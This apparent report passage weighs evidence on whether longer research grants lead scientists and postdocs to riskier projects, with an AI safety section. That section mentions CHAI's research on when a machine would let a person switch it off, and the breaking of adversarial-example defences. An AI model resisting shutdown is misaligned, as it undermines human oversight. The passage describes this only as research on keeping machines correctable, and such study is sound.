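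The gap between 78 percent and one percentage point is smaller than it looks. Myers and Tham asked about adding one grant to a professor's existing funding, and varied that grant's terms slightly. The Fast Grants survey asked about removing the restrictions on all of a scientist's funding. A PI whose other grants still require specific results can't do much with one flexible grant, but she might rebuild her whole programme if all her grants were flexible. The Fast Grants question also combined permanence with freedom, so it can't show how many scientists would have changed their research if their grants had lasted longer but kept the same restrictions.

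The Fast Grants recipients were not typical scientists either. According to RealKM (2021), an online magazine on knowledge management, the programme made more than 260 grants worth over $50 million in total and was open only to PIs already working on Covid-19. About 57 percent of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey spent an average of 9 percent of their working time on fundraising, so the Fast Grants recipients probably had more to gain from a change. Only 81 recipients answered the question, and the founders wanted to show that ordinary funding works badly.

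Some donors have acted on these views. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation in Palo Alto founded in 2021 with $650 million in pledges, gives scientists eight years of funding that isn't tied to a project. Fortune (2023) reports that the institute drew on lessons from Fast Grants. HHMI has lengthened its terms from five years to seven. Both programmes offer freedom as well as time, as HHMI did in the 1990s, so their results will be just as hard to interpret.

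### Why professors' answers may not apply to postdocs

All four studies are about people who lead research. HHMI investigators had tenure or were on track for it, the Japanese sample consisted of professors, Myers and Tham surveyed only professors, and Fast Grants went to PIs. None covers the choices of staff whose jobs end with the grant.

The group closest to postdocs in Myers and Tham's survey is professors outside the tenure system, whose contracts lasted about two and a half years on average. Extra grant time did less to make them choose risky projects than it did for other professors. Longer grants might still help postdocs take risks, because the survey's hypothetical grant lengthened only the research money, not the professor's contract. A postdoc paid from a longer grant might also have a longer job, which is the kind of security that made tenured professors respond to extra grant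 time.

Whether a longer grant leads to longer staff contracts depends on the PI. Professors often told Myers and Tham that a longer grant would let them offer staff longer contracts. In the first experiment, however, they would spend about a third of the money on other people's salaries, and the length of the grant had no clear effect on that share. The survey doesn't show how long the contracts would be.

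Unlike a tenured professor, a postdoc on a longer contract still needs papers for her next application, and a hiring committee won't give her credit for a risky project that failed. If she starts looking for work nine months before her contract ends, she has 51 months to do research first on a five-year contract, compared with 15 on a two-year one. Fifty-one months is enough time to recover from one failed project. Tenured professors also differ from postdocs in age, reputation and resources, so their greater willingness to take risks may not come from job security alone.

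The PI usually chooses the project, so longer grants could also lead to bolder research and worse career prospects for the staff, unless she lets them work on something safer as well.

### AI safety research with a long horizon

Research can take years because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, or because the question itself requires long observation. A study of how people's reliance on AI advice changes over five years needs five years of observation, however many people work on it. By contrast, a test of a newly released model may lose much of its value within months, when the developer replaces the model. A group with a one-year grant can do such a test well but can hardly do the five-year study at all.

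The research behind CHAI, the Berkeley centre, developed over nearly two decades. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem of working out what an agent wants from how it behaves, known as inverse reinforcement learning. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, worked with Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel on a version in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to learn it while helping her. The group then used similar reasoning to study when a machine would let someone switch it off. A machine that is unsure what the person wants has less reason to stop her, because her decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

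This work needed a long horizon, but not necessarily a long grant. Each paper was a project of ordinary length, and Russell's permanent post let him continue the research as students came and went. The 2016 paper appeared a few months before Open Philanthropy made its first five-year grant to CHAI, so the grant can't have caused it, though it may have helped the group develop the idea afterwards. Sandberg drew a similar lesson from FHI, where he valued both time and the freedom to choose topics. A line of research can continue on short grants if one person stays, though the students and postdocs who contribute to it may each see only a small part.

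Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system, shows a different problem with short horizons. In 2018 Anish Athalye of MIT and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly before the conference took place. A funder reviewing one of those defences a few months earlier would have seen a successful project with a prestigious publication.

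But longer grants would not obviously have prevented this. The defences needed better tests, and a few people supplied them quickly. The case supports judging results after others have had time to attack them. A funder could do this by making a later award depend on whether a defence had held up. The case is weaker support for giving everyone in the field long employment contracts, since some of the most useful work was done quickly.

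None of the four studies looked at AI safety groups separately. Myers and Tham's sample includes 703 professors in engineering, mathematics and related fields, but few of them are likely to work on AI safety. These professors would give up about $60,000 for a grant that lasted one year longer, which is close to the overall average. Comparing existing awards would have the same problem as the HHMI study. In the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, for instance, the grants that could last four years were also the larger ones.

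A funder could get better evidence by assigning grant lengths at random. Suppose it gave 50 groups two-year grants and another 50 four-year grants, with the same yearly budget, and recorded which groups started a risky project. A trial of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points. Myers and Tham's results imply a difference of about 3 points for tenured professors, and detecting that would take more than 4,000 grants of each length. The same trial would have a better chance of detecting an effect on how long staff stay, because grant length affects their jobs more directly than it affects a professor's choice of project.
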